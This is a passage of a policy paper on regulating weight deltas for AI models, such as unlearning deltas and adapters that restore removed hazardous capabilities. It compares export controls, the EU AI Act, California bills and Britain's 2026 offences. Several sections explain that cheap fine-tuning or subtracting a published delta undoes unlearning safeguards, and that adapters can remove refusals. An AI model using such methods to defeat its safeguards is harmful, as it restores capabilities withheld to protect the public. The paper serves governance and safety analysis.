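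The biggest difference is who can make the enabling file. If the lock is sound, only the manufacturer can issue a working key for the switch, so a government can control every key by regulating one company. Anyone with an open-weight model can train an adapter without the developer's help, and that adapter falls outside the definition of activation. An unlearning delta would probably fall outside it too, because the developer didn't build it as an activation mechanism and it works on every copy of the model. Even the key to a tiered model, which looks like the best match, would fit only if the developer trained a separate model for each customer.

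A less prominent part of the encryption rules better suits adapters made by outsiders. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013) explains when, under US rules, hardware components made for mass-market products can share those products' exemption from the main encryption controls. A replacement part that does the same job as the original can qualify, but a component that adds or improves encryption functions can't, nor can an accessory that turns a consumer product into one for the police or military.

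A rule on deltas could similarly exempt an open-weight model and still control an adapter that restores a hazardous capability to it, whoever made the adapter. The rule would cover companies and laboratories that exchange such adapters privately, but not someone who posts one openly, unless officials also narrowed the exclusion for published material.

### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

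In 2013, the Wassenaar members added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning software designed or modified to evade monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also extract or change data, or make the device run someone else's instructions. According to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*, the controls were aimed at surveillance suppliers such as FinFisher and HackingTeam.

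The members controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Negotiators told Just Security that they wanted to curb the trade in surveillance systems without restricting the exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws) that researchers often use. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reports similar assurances from officials but still identifies areas of concern, including the control on development technology. Explaining a flaw to the people who must fix it may require explaining how an attacker would exploit it, and that explanation can look a lot like technology for developing an exploit.

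The American government confirmed these fears when it proposed its own version in May 2015. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) sets out a licence requirement for every destination except Canada. The controls would have covered proprietary research on computers' vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, as well as penetration-testing tools, which security teams use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses. Officials would normally have refused a licence for anything that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. They could also have asked applicants for source code.

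A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product might therefore have needed a licence to tell the company how the flaw worked. The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments. Many said the entries covered more than their drafters intended and would put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate work. Many also warned the control on development technology could cripple security research. The government dropped the proposal and went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate the text.

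### The 2017 exclusions and the 2021 American rule

The members published their revisions in December 2017. They narrowed the entries on hardware and software by using the phrase "command and control", which describes malicious tools more precisely. They also excluded "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the controls on technology. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.

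Virus Bulletin welcomed the exclusions in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017). It had feared that the old wording could seriously hinder vulnerability disclosure and work against botnets (networks of hijacked computers). SecurityWeek reported that the new wording was still broad enough to harm researchers.

The United States adopted the revised controls in October 2021, together with a licence exception that allows exports to most destinations. The exception doesn't cover embargoed countries or, in general, the governments of a longer list of countries. It also doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without the system owner's permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected 170 extra licence applications a year, costing exporters about $2,520 in total. That figure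 covers the time spent filling in applications but not the legal work of finding out whether one is needed, which probably costs a small research group more.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) confirm that the resulting rule's entries control tools that generate, deliver or direct exploits, and unpublished technology for developing exploits, but, oddly, not exploits themselves, even if they are unpublished and ready to run. Military exploits may fall under separate arms rules.

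A rule on deltas shouldn't copy the cyber rule's choice of what to control. That would leave the restoring delta uncontrolled and restrict the software and know-how used to make it, but people use the same software for ordinary fine-tuning. The encryption rules are a better model because they control the enabling item itself. The cyber rule is more useful as a guide to what to exclude.

The cyber rule might already apply to one kind of delta, an adapter trained solely to restore a model's ability to write working exploits. Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate intrusion software, and government lawyers could argue that such an adapter fits. The company that trained it could answer that an adapter is a table of numbers rather than a program, and that the restored skill is just as useful for testing defences.

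### What a repair can reveal

A software patch is the closest parallel to an unlearning delta. Each records the difference between a version with a problem and a version without it, so it can show an attacker where the problem was. Hackers had been studying patches by hand for years when *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) showed that a computer could do part of the work. The paper's techniques automatically generated exploits for five Microsoft programs by comparing each program with its patched version.

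Errata Security called the paper "a bit overstated" in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), because the paper's exploits were not fully working attacks and it had automated only one of many steps. This objection to the automation claim doesn't affect the more basic finding that a repair can reveal the flaw, which the hackers' manual work also supports.

Software companies publish patches anyway because the danger falls as users install them. Brumley and colleagues warned that releasing a patch in stages may let attackers who receive it early break into machines that are still waiting for it. Defenders can prevent such attacks by patching machines first, since an exploit doesn't work once the flaw is fixed.

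Defenders can't get ahead of attackers by installing an unlearning delta quickly, as they can with a software patch, because someone who wants to misuse a model runs their own copy and has no reason to install the delta. Reversing the delta also takes only a subtraction, whereas turning a software patch into a working attack takes skill.

Developers also have less need to distribute a delta than software vendors have to distribute a patch. A vendor's customers need a patch for software they already run, whereas a developer who has kept the original model private can release the unlearned one instead. If the original is public, a hospital that uses it might want the delta so that it can remove the hazardous capability from its copy without downloading a new model. Publishing the delta would do little harm in that case.

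Wassenaar's treatment of software updates would not work well for weight deltas. Entry 4D004 excludes software that only provides updates, if the system's owner authorises each update and the updated software is neither intrusion software nor a tool covered by the entry. An unlearning delta would pass a similar test when someone adds it to the original model, because the result lacks the hazardous capability. But subtracting the same delta from the unlearned model restores that capability, which is the kind of outcome the rule is meant to prevent. A workable test would have to cover both adding and subtracting the delta, and take into account which versions of the model the recipient can get.

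### Exclusions for safety researchers

If a government required a licence to send any unlearning or restoring delta abroad, or to share one with a foreign colleague within the country, researchers who test safeguards would need exclusions for much of their ordinary work. The table compares some likely transfers with the nearest case under the American cyber rule.

| Transfer | Nearest case under the cyber rule | Reasonable treatment for deltas |
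|---|---|---|
| A researcher sends a restoring delta to the developer whose safeguard it defeats | Explaining an exploit to the software's maker: no licence | No licence |
| Two laboratories exchange restoring deltas to compare unlearning methods | General research sharing: outside the disclosure exclusion | No licence between approved institutions |
| A host sends a leaked delta to investigators | Incident response: usually no licence | No licence |
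| A team shares an unlearning delta whose original model is public | Published software: outside the regulations | Outside the rule |
| Someone sends a delta to a person they have reason to think will misuse it | Licence exception unavailable | Licence required |

The disclosure exclusion would need rewording, because it covers only recipients responsible for fixing the flaw. For a hosted model, that recipient is the developer. For an open-weight model, nobody can repair copies already downloaded, so a strict reading might leave no eligible recipient. A rule on deltas should also cover disclosure to developers preparing their next release, hosts that can remove files, and government testers such as AISI.

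Sharing between researchers is the largest gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its exclusions don't cover the routine exchange of vulnerability information for general research. Researchers can still use the exclusion for fundamental research, but only if they intend to publish. That condition suits cybersecurity fairly well, because a researcher can often publish the details of a flaw once the vendor has fixed it. A restoring delta may never be safe to publish, yet other laboratories may need it to check a claim that an unlearning method has failed.

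The cyber rule's licence exception offers a way to handle this, because it favours certain recipients, including banks, insurers, hospitals and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A delta rule could do the same for universities and safety institutes that agree to store the files securely. Independent researchers would need a cheap, quick way to apply for approval. The cyber exception also allows most sharing with foreign nationals inside the United States, and a delta rule would need the same provision because many research teams are international.

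Conditions on recipients can still make well-meant work subject to licensing. In one of the bureau's examples, a security specialist wants to train a foreign partner company's staff to respond to attacks. The specialist needs a licence because a few officials from the company's home government will attend. A workshop on unlearning that included foreign regulators could also need a licence if the organisers handed out a restoring delta, but they could avoid this by demonstrating the restored model on their own server.

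The dispute over the 2015 proposal is also a good reason to control only the file. Researchers should be able to publish their test scores, explain why an unlearning method failed and discuss attacks with colleagues without asking permission. A detailed account can help an outsider train a restoring delta, but developers need the same account to build a better safeguard. A rule that covered such accounts would also bring back the control on development technology that alarmed security researchers.

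## Laws that regulate modified models by compute or by purpose

Export controls apply when someone sends a file abroad or shares it with a foreigner. A domestic law can apply sooner, when someone modifies a model or merely keeps the result, but it has to separate a few dangerous modifications from a huge number of harmless ones. The European Union and California have mostly done this by counting the computing operations that went into a model or a modification. Britain's 2026 law on AI tools for producing images of child sexual abuse depends instead on what someone made a file for. It is probably the closest any country has come to banning a kind of weight delta.

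### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model carries "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

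The Act leaves open when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Modifiers who don't know that figure and can't estimate it instead use a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The Commission also uses 10²³ as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose at all, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (July 2026) still gives that figure.

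For language models, the Commission accepts the same approximation as the American export rule, six operations for each parameter and each training token. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens therefore takes about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

A third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so this fine-tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of roughly 800,000.

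If the modifier knows how much compute the original training used and retrains the whole model, the number of parameters cancels out of the comparison, and the modification crosses the line only if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 550 billion tokens and attacked them with 305 million. To cross the line, they would have needed over 183 billion, about 600 times as many as they used in the attack. Subtracting an unlearning delta involves no training, so it would count as zero compute unless officials included the compute used to make the delta, as the guidelines do when adding up the total for merged models.

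### Why the threshold is so high

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burdens. For a similar reason, the American export rule gave models derived from published weights a 25% allowance.

The one-third rule is meant to divide responsibility along a supply chain. A modification that large probably involves a lot of new data, and the European Commission thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how it will change the systemic risk. The modifier therefore takes on a provider's duties, but only has to document the modification. The Commission made the threshold relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, and it wanted to treat modifiers of large and small models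 alike.

By implication, original providers should be able to foresee smaller modifications. A company that publishes a systemic-risk model after using unlearning to remove a hazardous capability arguably has to consider in its risk assessment that somebody may restore it for a few hundred dollars. This puts the burden on a company the Commission can find, which is probably more useful than pursuing everyone who uploads an adapter.

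The risk-assessment duty applies only to models with systemic risk, and researchers have mostly shown that capabilities can be restored with little compute on much smaller models. O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, which is below even the indicator for general-purpose models. That indicator also requires a model to generate language, or to turn text into images or video, so the protein model ESM-2 and the genome model Evo 2 probably wouldn't count as general-purpose whatever their size.

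The one-third figure is also only an indicator, and the guidelines don't bind the courts. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's systemic risk, and the Commission could argue that a tiny delta restoring knowledge of pathogens does. Its own FAQ would make that argument awkward, because it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third figure.

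Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to request measures such as recalling a model from the market. However, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, expects to keep relying mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

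The guidelines have more effect on an unlearning delta that the developer keeps. They treat everything a provider does to a model after pre-training begins as part of one model's lifecycle, so the original and the unlearned version are the same model. For a systemic-risk model, the duty to guard against theft therefore applies to both. The AI Office also counts the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, which the provider must report. If the unlearned version were already public, a company whose delta was stolen would struggle to argue that it had lost nothing important. The company also couldn't avoid these duties by citing the unlearning, because the European Commission doesn't accept mitigations as grounds for removing a model from the systemic-risk category.

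### California's two bills

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, dealt with small modifications more directly. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such a model, or a "covered model derivative", from causing or materially enabling critical harms such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and certain copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning that exceeded that level and cost over $10 million would have created a new covered model with its own responsible developer.

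The fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047 was meant to determine who was responsible for a modification, leaving the original developer responsible for smaller ones. If someone had cheaply restored a hazardous capability to a published model, a court might have had to decide whether the original developer had taken reasonable care to prevent it. But the bill defined derivatives as copies of a model, so a delta in a repository would probably not have counted as one until someone applied it.

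Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. One of his objections was that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. The later experiments on protein and genome models give that objection some support, although none measured the ability to cause harm.

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, exactly a year later, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly requires transparency: the largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and developers of "frontier models" must publish a report when they deploy a new one or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material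 modifications.

SB 53 counts both initial training and fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which stops developers from avoiding the law by splitting up their training. For example, a company that uses 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations for its first training run and 2 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning crosses the threshold with a total of 1.01 × 10²⁶. Someone who fine-tunes a frontier model counts as a frontier developer only if they have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. SB 53 would therefore not cover an outsider's delta that restores a hazardous capability. If the original developer restored the capability and deployed the result, it might have to publish a new report, but it wouldn't need permission.

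### Britain's offence of possessing an image generator

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has no computing threshold. Section 72 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation ..." child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form". The Act creates near-identical offences in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

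The Act provides several defences, which the accused has to prove. Someone charged with possession can show that they were sent the file without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone charged with possessing or supplying a generator can show that they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect. Other defences cover the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom, and people working to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Hosts commit no offence by storing a user's file if they didn't know what it was and promptly remove it once they find out, which gives repositories a legal reason to act even where their own rules are vague.

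Anyone who tests whether a model can produce illegal images risks breaking the law, so testing needs separate legal treatment. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a power for ministers to let chosen organisations possess image generators for purposes such as measuring the generators' capabilities. When the government announced the plan, the intended testers included technology companies and child-safety charities, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

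The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), but only some provisions took effect that June. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* shows that the image-generator offence was still not in force in late August.

### Whether an adapter alone is covered

The British wording probably covers an adapter, even though an adapter can't make an image until someone attaches it to a base model. "Information in electronic form" easily covers a table of numbers, and "facilitating" covers a file that supplies only part of what is needed. When the House of Lords debated the offence, the government said it targeted fine-tuned models that "facilitate" the creation of abuse material (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Ministers later supported wording that covered cloud services as well as programs on a hard drive (Parallel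 Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

The factsheet says the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise ordinary models and sometimes sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse imagery, found one web page with links to optimised models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims. In effect, the law prohibits the modification but not the general-purpose base model, a distinction the American export rule did not make.

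An unlearning delta is a harder case. Suppose a developer removes an image model's ability to produce abuse material and publishes the delta. Possessing the file would not seem to be an offence, because the developer made it to prevent such images, even if subtracting it from the cleaned model would restore the ability. Anyone who subtracted it in order to make the images would be adapting a thing for that use, and would commit the offence at that point. A purpose rule therefore works well for a file that can either remove or restore an ability, but the file can circulate freely until someone misuses it.

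People share image adapters on a scale that makes compute thresholds useless here. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making images of identifiable people, overwhelmingly women. People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. Making a variant could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a consumer computer.

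The Commission's second method for estimating computing power multiplies the number of chips, the time in seconds, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed actually used. For one chip running for 15 minutes at half of an assumed 10¹⁴ operations per second, that gives

1 × 900 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 = 4.5 × 10¹⁶ operations

This is about 740,000 times below the lower of the EU's two fixed thresholds.

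Hawkins and colleagues counted deepfake models in general, so a different British offence is more relevant to most of their examples. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, covers generators of "purported intimate images". It prohibits making or supplying these generators, but not possessing them, and the maximum sentence is three years. Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the maker or supplier meant the generator to produce such images. They don't have to prove what the maker privately intended. The accused has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the generator to make such images without consent. An adapter that reproduces someone's face can also make ordinary portraits, so a case might depend on its title, description and sample pictures.

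Since 2 December 2026, an EU purpose rule has prohibited AI systems for generating child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. According to the law firm Cooley, the ban applies to a provider if the system is intended to generate such material, or if its safeguards are inadequate and the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". The maker of an adapter could argue that the file alone isn't an AI system, while the base model's developer could argue that attaching an adapter is a significant modification. The developer's argument looks weak when attaching a ready-made adapter takes only a click.

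### Applying a purpose rule to biology and hacking

A purpose rule suits abuse imagery because the images are illegal for almost everyone, so a court doesn't have to consider what the user wanted them for. Knowledge of pathogens is different because it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2, which made it better at identifying mutations that help SARS-CoV-2 escape antibodies. A vaccine maker could use that information to keep vaccines effective, but someone designing a more dangerous virus could train the same adapter on the same genomes to defeat them. Similarly, an adapter that restores a model's ability to write exploits could help a security company test its clients' networks or help a criminal break into them.

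Britain already has purpose rules in both fields. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 prohibits biological agents and toxins of a type and in a quantity that have no peaceful justification, as well as equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. A court can treat quantity as evidence of purpose, since a vaccine laboratory doesn't need tonnes of anthrax. Quantity doesn't indicate the purpose of a delta, because one copy is as useful as a thousand. A delta is also not an agent or, on an ordinary reading, equipment designed to use one.

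The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply an article, including electronic data, intending someone to use it in a hacking offence, or to supply one believing that someone is likely to use it that way. The Act could already cover a hacking adapter sold to criminals. It would be much harder to apply to someone who posted the same adapter as a research tool and could plausibly deny both the intention and the belief.

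The table shows how three possible wordings of a law on biological weapons would treat four files. One wording copies the image-generator offence, another copies the reasonable-person test and the defence in section 99, and the last covers anything that could help, whatever its purpose.

| File | "Made for use" in creating a weapon | Reasonable-person test with the reasonable-steps defence | "Capable of" helping to create a weapon |
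|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter advertised as a weapons aid | Covered, even if it doesn't work | Covered, even if it doesn't work | Covered only if it works |
| Vaccine laboratory's virology adapter, kept on its own server | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| The same adapter, posted openly without explanation | Very hard to prove | Uncertain | Covered |
| Unlearning delta for a model whose original is secret | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if the unlearned model is available |

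The purpose wordings work worst for the last two rows, where someone with good intentions has made a dangerous file. This is rare with abuse imagery, because hardly anyone innocently trains an adapter to produce it, but it may be the usual case in biology. The "capable of" wording would cover these files, but it would also criminalise ordinary virology unless the law included a licensing system.

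The defence in section 99 suggests a compromise. Lawmakers could accept that most people who make a virology adapter have good reasons, but require them to take reasonable steps to prevent others from misusing it. A laboratory that kept the adapter on a secure server and checked its users would be safe from prosecution, while one that posted it openly would have to justify the decision. Officials would need to publish their test for deltas and its threshold in advance, so that makers can tell whether they risk prison.

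Copying the ban on possession would be a mistake. Few people have a legitimate reason to hold a generator of abuse images, so a short list of authorised testers may be enough. But thousands of biologists and security researchers have good reasons to hold models that contain information about viruses or exploits. Under a possession ban, Zhong and Raghunathan would have needed permission before partly restoring Zephyr's hazardous knowledge, or would have had to persuade a court that their work helped to prevent crime. A law limited to supply, with an exception for approved laboratories, would avoid putting researchers in that position.

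## The debate over releasing open-weight models

Britain's image-generator offence, the EU's one-third rule and California's reporting duties all leave developers free to publish a model's weights. People disagree about whether developers should keep that freedom, and the dispute intensified in 2026 as Chinese open-weight models narrowed the gap with American closed models. Most people in the dispute argue about whole models and hardly mention deltas, but their positions would lead to very different treatment of a delta that restores a hazardous capability.

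### The NTIA report and marginal risk

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, published its report in July 2024. The agency found that open weights are beneficial because they reduce a few large companies' control of the market and let people with fewer resources take part in AI research. It judged the dangers by marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. By this measure, a model adds almost no risk by explaining how to grow a common bacterium, because textbooks explain it too.

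NTIA advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now, because it found the evidence too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The Trump administration was more supportive of open release. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

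A weakness of the marginal-risk test is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each new model is only 2% more useful to an attacker than the last, a reviewer could approve 20 in a row even though usefulness to attackers rose by 49% in total.

### Chinese models and the American response

Since 2025, the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories, according to the Atlantic Council. One of them is Kimi K3, whose weights became public on 27 July 2026. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) places it within one generation of the best American models. American officials have suggested restricting Chinese models, although the government's AI risk review does not cover open weights, according to Tech Policy Press.

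Three days before the Kimi K3 release, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, signed a letter opposing broad limits on open-weight models, published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google joined later, and the list grew to 77 names, though ComplexDiscovery noted that Anthropic and Amazon had still not signed. The signatories concede that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse", which is the problem with a delta that restores hazardous capabilities. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They offer no evidence that defenders gain more than attackers, and many of them sell chips, cloud services or software that open models make more valuable.

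How much a restriction could achieve depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that in July, American and British government testers rated recent Chinese models well behind in hacking ability. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and made its weights available two weeks later. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that American government testers put the model about four months behind the US frontier in hacking.

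Anthropic's own tests suggest an even smaller gap. GLM-5.3 produced a complete, working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. By the end of August, anyone could download a model that did nearly as well on these tests as the one Anthropic had restricted in April. If open-weight models keep catching up at this pace, a withheld delta that restores hacking skills could become far less useful to attackers within a few months.

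### China's draft controls

President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness" in a speech on 17 July, and some observers took this as a promise to keep releasing weights. Webster points out that Xi also asked for security and controllability, and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance these with openness. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see officials moving towards a three-tier system in which developers would release basic capabilities freely, submit frontier ones to a security review, and keep the most sensitive models inside China.

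On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict exports of AI technology for finding software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), sending a model that contains restricted technology abroad to run on local machines would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website or an API would not. The American directive on Mythos and Fable takes the opposite approach on this point. The controls would not cover technology that is already public.

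The draft would suit deltas better than the dormant American entry for model weights, because the draft describes what a technology does instead of counting training operations. A small adapter that restores the ability to write malware might fall under the ban if its maker sent it privately to a customer abroad. If the adapter were already on a public site, the controls would not apply. It is less clear whether someone would need a licence to post it for the first time. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some first releases would need a licence.

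*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open weights. If the shift happens, governments and companies that build on Chinese models will have to plan for the supply of new ones to end. They could keep the models they have already downloaded and would probably rely more on deltas to update them. Restrictions on sharing deltas would then be hardest on people who have no newer base model to switch to.

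### Restricting models before release

The best argument for restricting models before release is that a government can later reverse a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken release. The Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, reasoned this way about files for 3D-printing guns. According to an account published by the University of Richmond, the judges declined to protect the publisher while the case went on because nobody could recall the files from the internet, whereas the harm to the publisher's rights would be temporary. An article in Tech Policy Press applies similar logic to AI, arguing that safety reviews have no force unless the government bans the models that fail them.

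The usual reply, quoted in the article from the reporter Tony Peng, is that a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the model anyway. This argument is persuasive when someone has already published the model in another country, but much weaker when the only copy is on one company's servers. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes requiring safety tests of every model, to avoid singling out a country.

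Deltas make such a review much harder to design. Reviewers who tested an unlearned model only as submitted would pass it even if a restoring delta was already circulating. Failing every model that an outsider could restore for a few hundred dollars would probably rule out most capable open-weight models, including carefully filtered ones. As a compromise, reviewers could give testers a fixed budget for restoring the capability, along with every relevant public delta, and judge the model by the result, though that result would depend almost entirely on the size of the budget.

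### Controlling only what officials can enforce

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thinks export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". With deltas, the obvious chokepoint is a company that holds an unlearning delta or a withheld module. Companies that rent out computing power would have trouble serving as another, because fine-tuning on virology papers for a day or so on two rented chips looks much the same whether the customer makes vaccines or wants to restore a missing capability.

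Critics can fairly object that a policy built around enforcement may restrict whoever is easiest to find. A known laboratory would need a licence to send its delta to a colleague in Canada, while an anonymous uploader would keep sharing a similar file without one. The policy is still better than a rule nobody can enforce, provided the uploader couldn't have made the laboratory's file.

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could enforce it. The answer depends on who the ban applies to. The United States could stop American developers from publishing weights and order American hosts to remove them, but copies would survive elsewhere. To stop American companies from running models they already have, the government would have to inspect private servers.

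A ban on Chinese models would also have to deal with the many thousands of models derived from them. An adapter that an American hospital trained for Alibaba's Qwen contains none of Qwen's original weights, so it is unclear whether it counts as a Chinese model. If the ban covered only complete models, people could evade it with the method used to release Alpaca in 2023. They could publish the difference between a permitted American model and a banned Chinese one of the same shape, and anyone could add that difference to the American model to reconstruct the Chinese one. If the ban covered deltas as well, officials would have to police a large amount of harmless work.

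### Protecting open release

Defenders of openness argue that restriction moves the risk elsewhere without reducing it. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) frames the policy question as whether the world should rely on American AI or on increasingly capable open models from China. Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices in the United States. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would do little about domestic misuse, and recommends judging each model separately.

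The evidence for displacement is suggestive at best. A Chinese company released an open model the day after the Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable in June, and an article in Lawfare cites this as proof that denying access doesn't keep America ahead. The directive can't have caused the release, because training a large model takes much longer than a day, but the episode does show that customers who lost access had an alternative.

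The evidence that open models help defenders is better in particular cases. Another Lawfare article describes a company that used a self-hosted open-weight model against an attacker, finishing in hours work that usually takes days, without sending its sensitive data to anyone else. The company might well have wanted an adapter that removed the model's refusals, since a model that won't discuss attack code is of limited use to defenders.

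The economic case for openness is weak for a delta that restores knowledge of pathogens. Hospitals and start-ups build on general models, and few of them need the knowledge that a developer removed as too dangerous. A narrow rule on these deltas would hardly affect competition with China. Only safety researchers and some biologists have a strong claim to share them, and the rule could exempt those groups.

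### Licences and the encryption cases

Licensing is a compromise between a ban and unrestricted release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which discusses tiered release, takes a similar middle path by pairing openness with investment in technical safeguards and in society's preparedness. A US licensing requirement would face a constitutional problem because the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that nobody knows whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

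The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence to publish it. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel ruled in his favour. They held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was expression, because cryptographers use it to convey ideas much as mathematicians use equations. They ruled that the licensing rules were therefore an unlawful restraint on speech before publication, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, applicants had no firm deadline for a final answer, and no court could review a refusal.

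The ruling is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the judges took no position on object code and the Ninth Circuit later withdrew the decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said the government may regulate what the code does if the regulation passes a moderately demanding test.

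Fixing the procedural faults is easier than deciding whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out the remedy in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor must decide quickly, give the courts a prompt chance to review the decision, and carry the burden of proving that the film is unprotected. For deltas, this would mean a short deadline, a published test for hazardous capabilities, and a judge who could overrule the agency within weeks.

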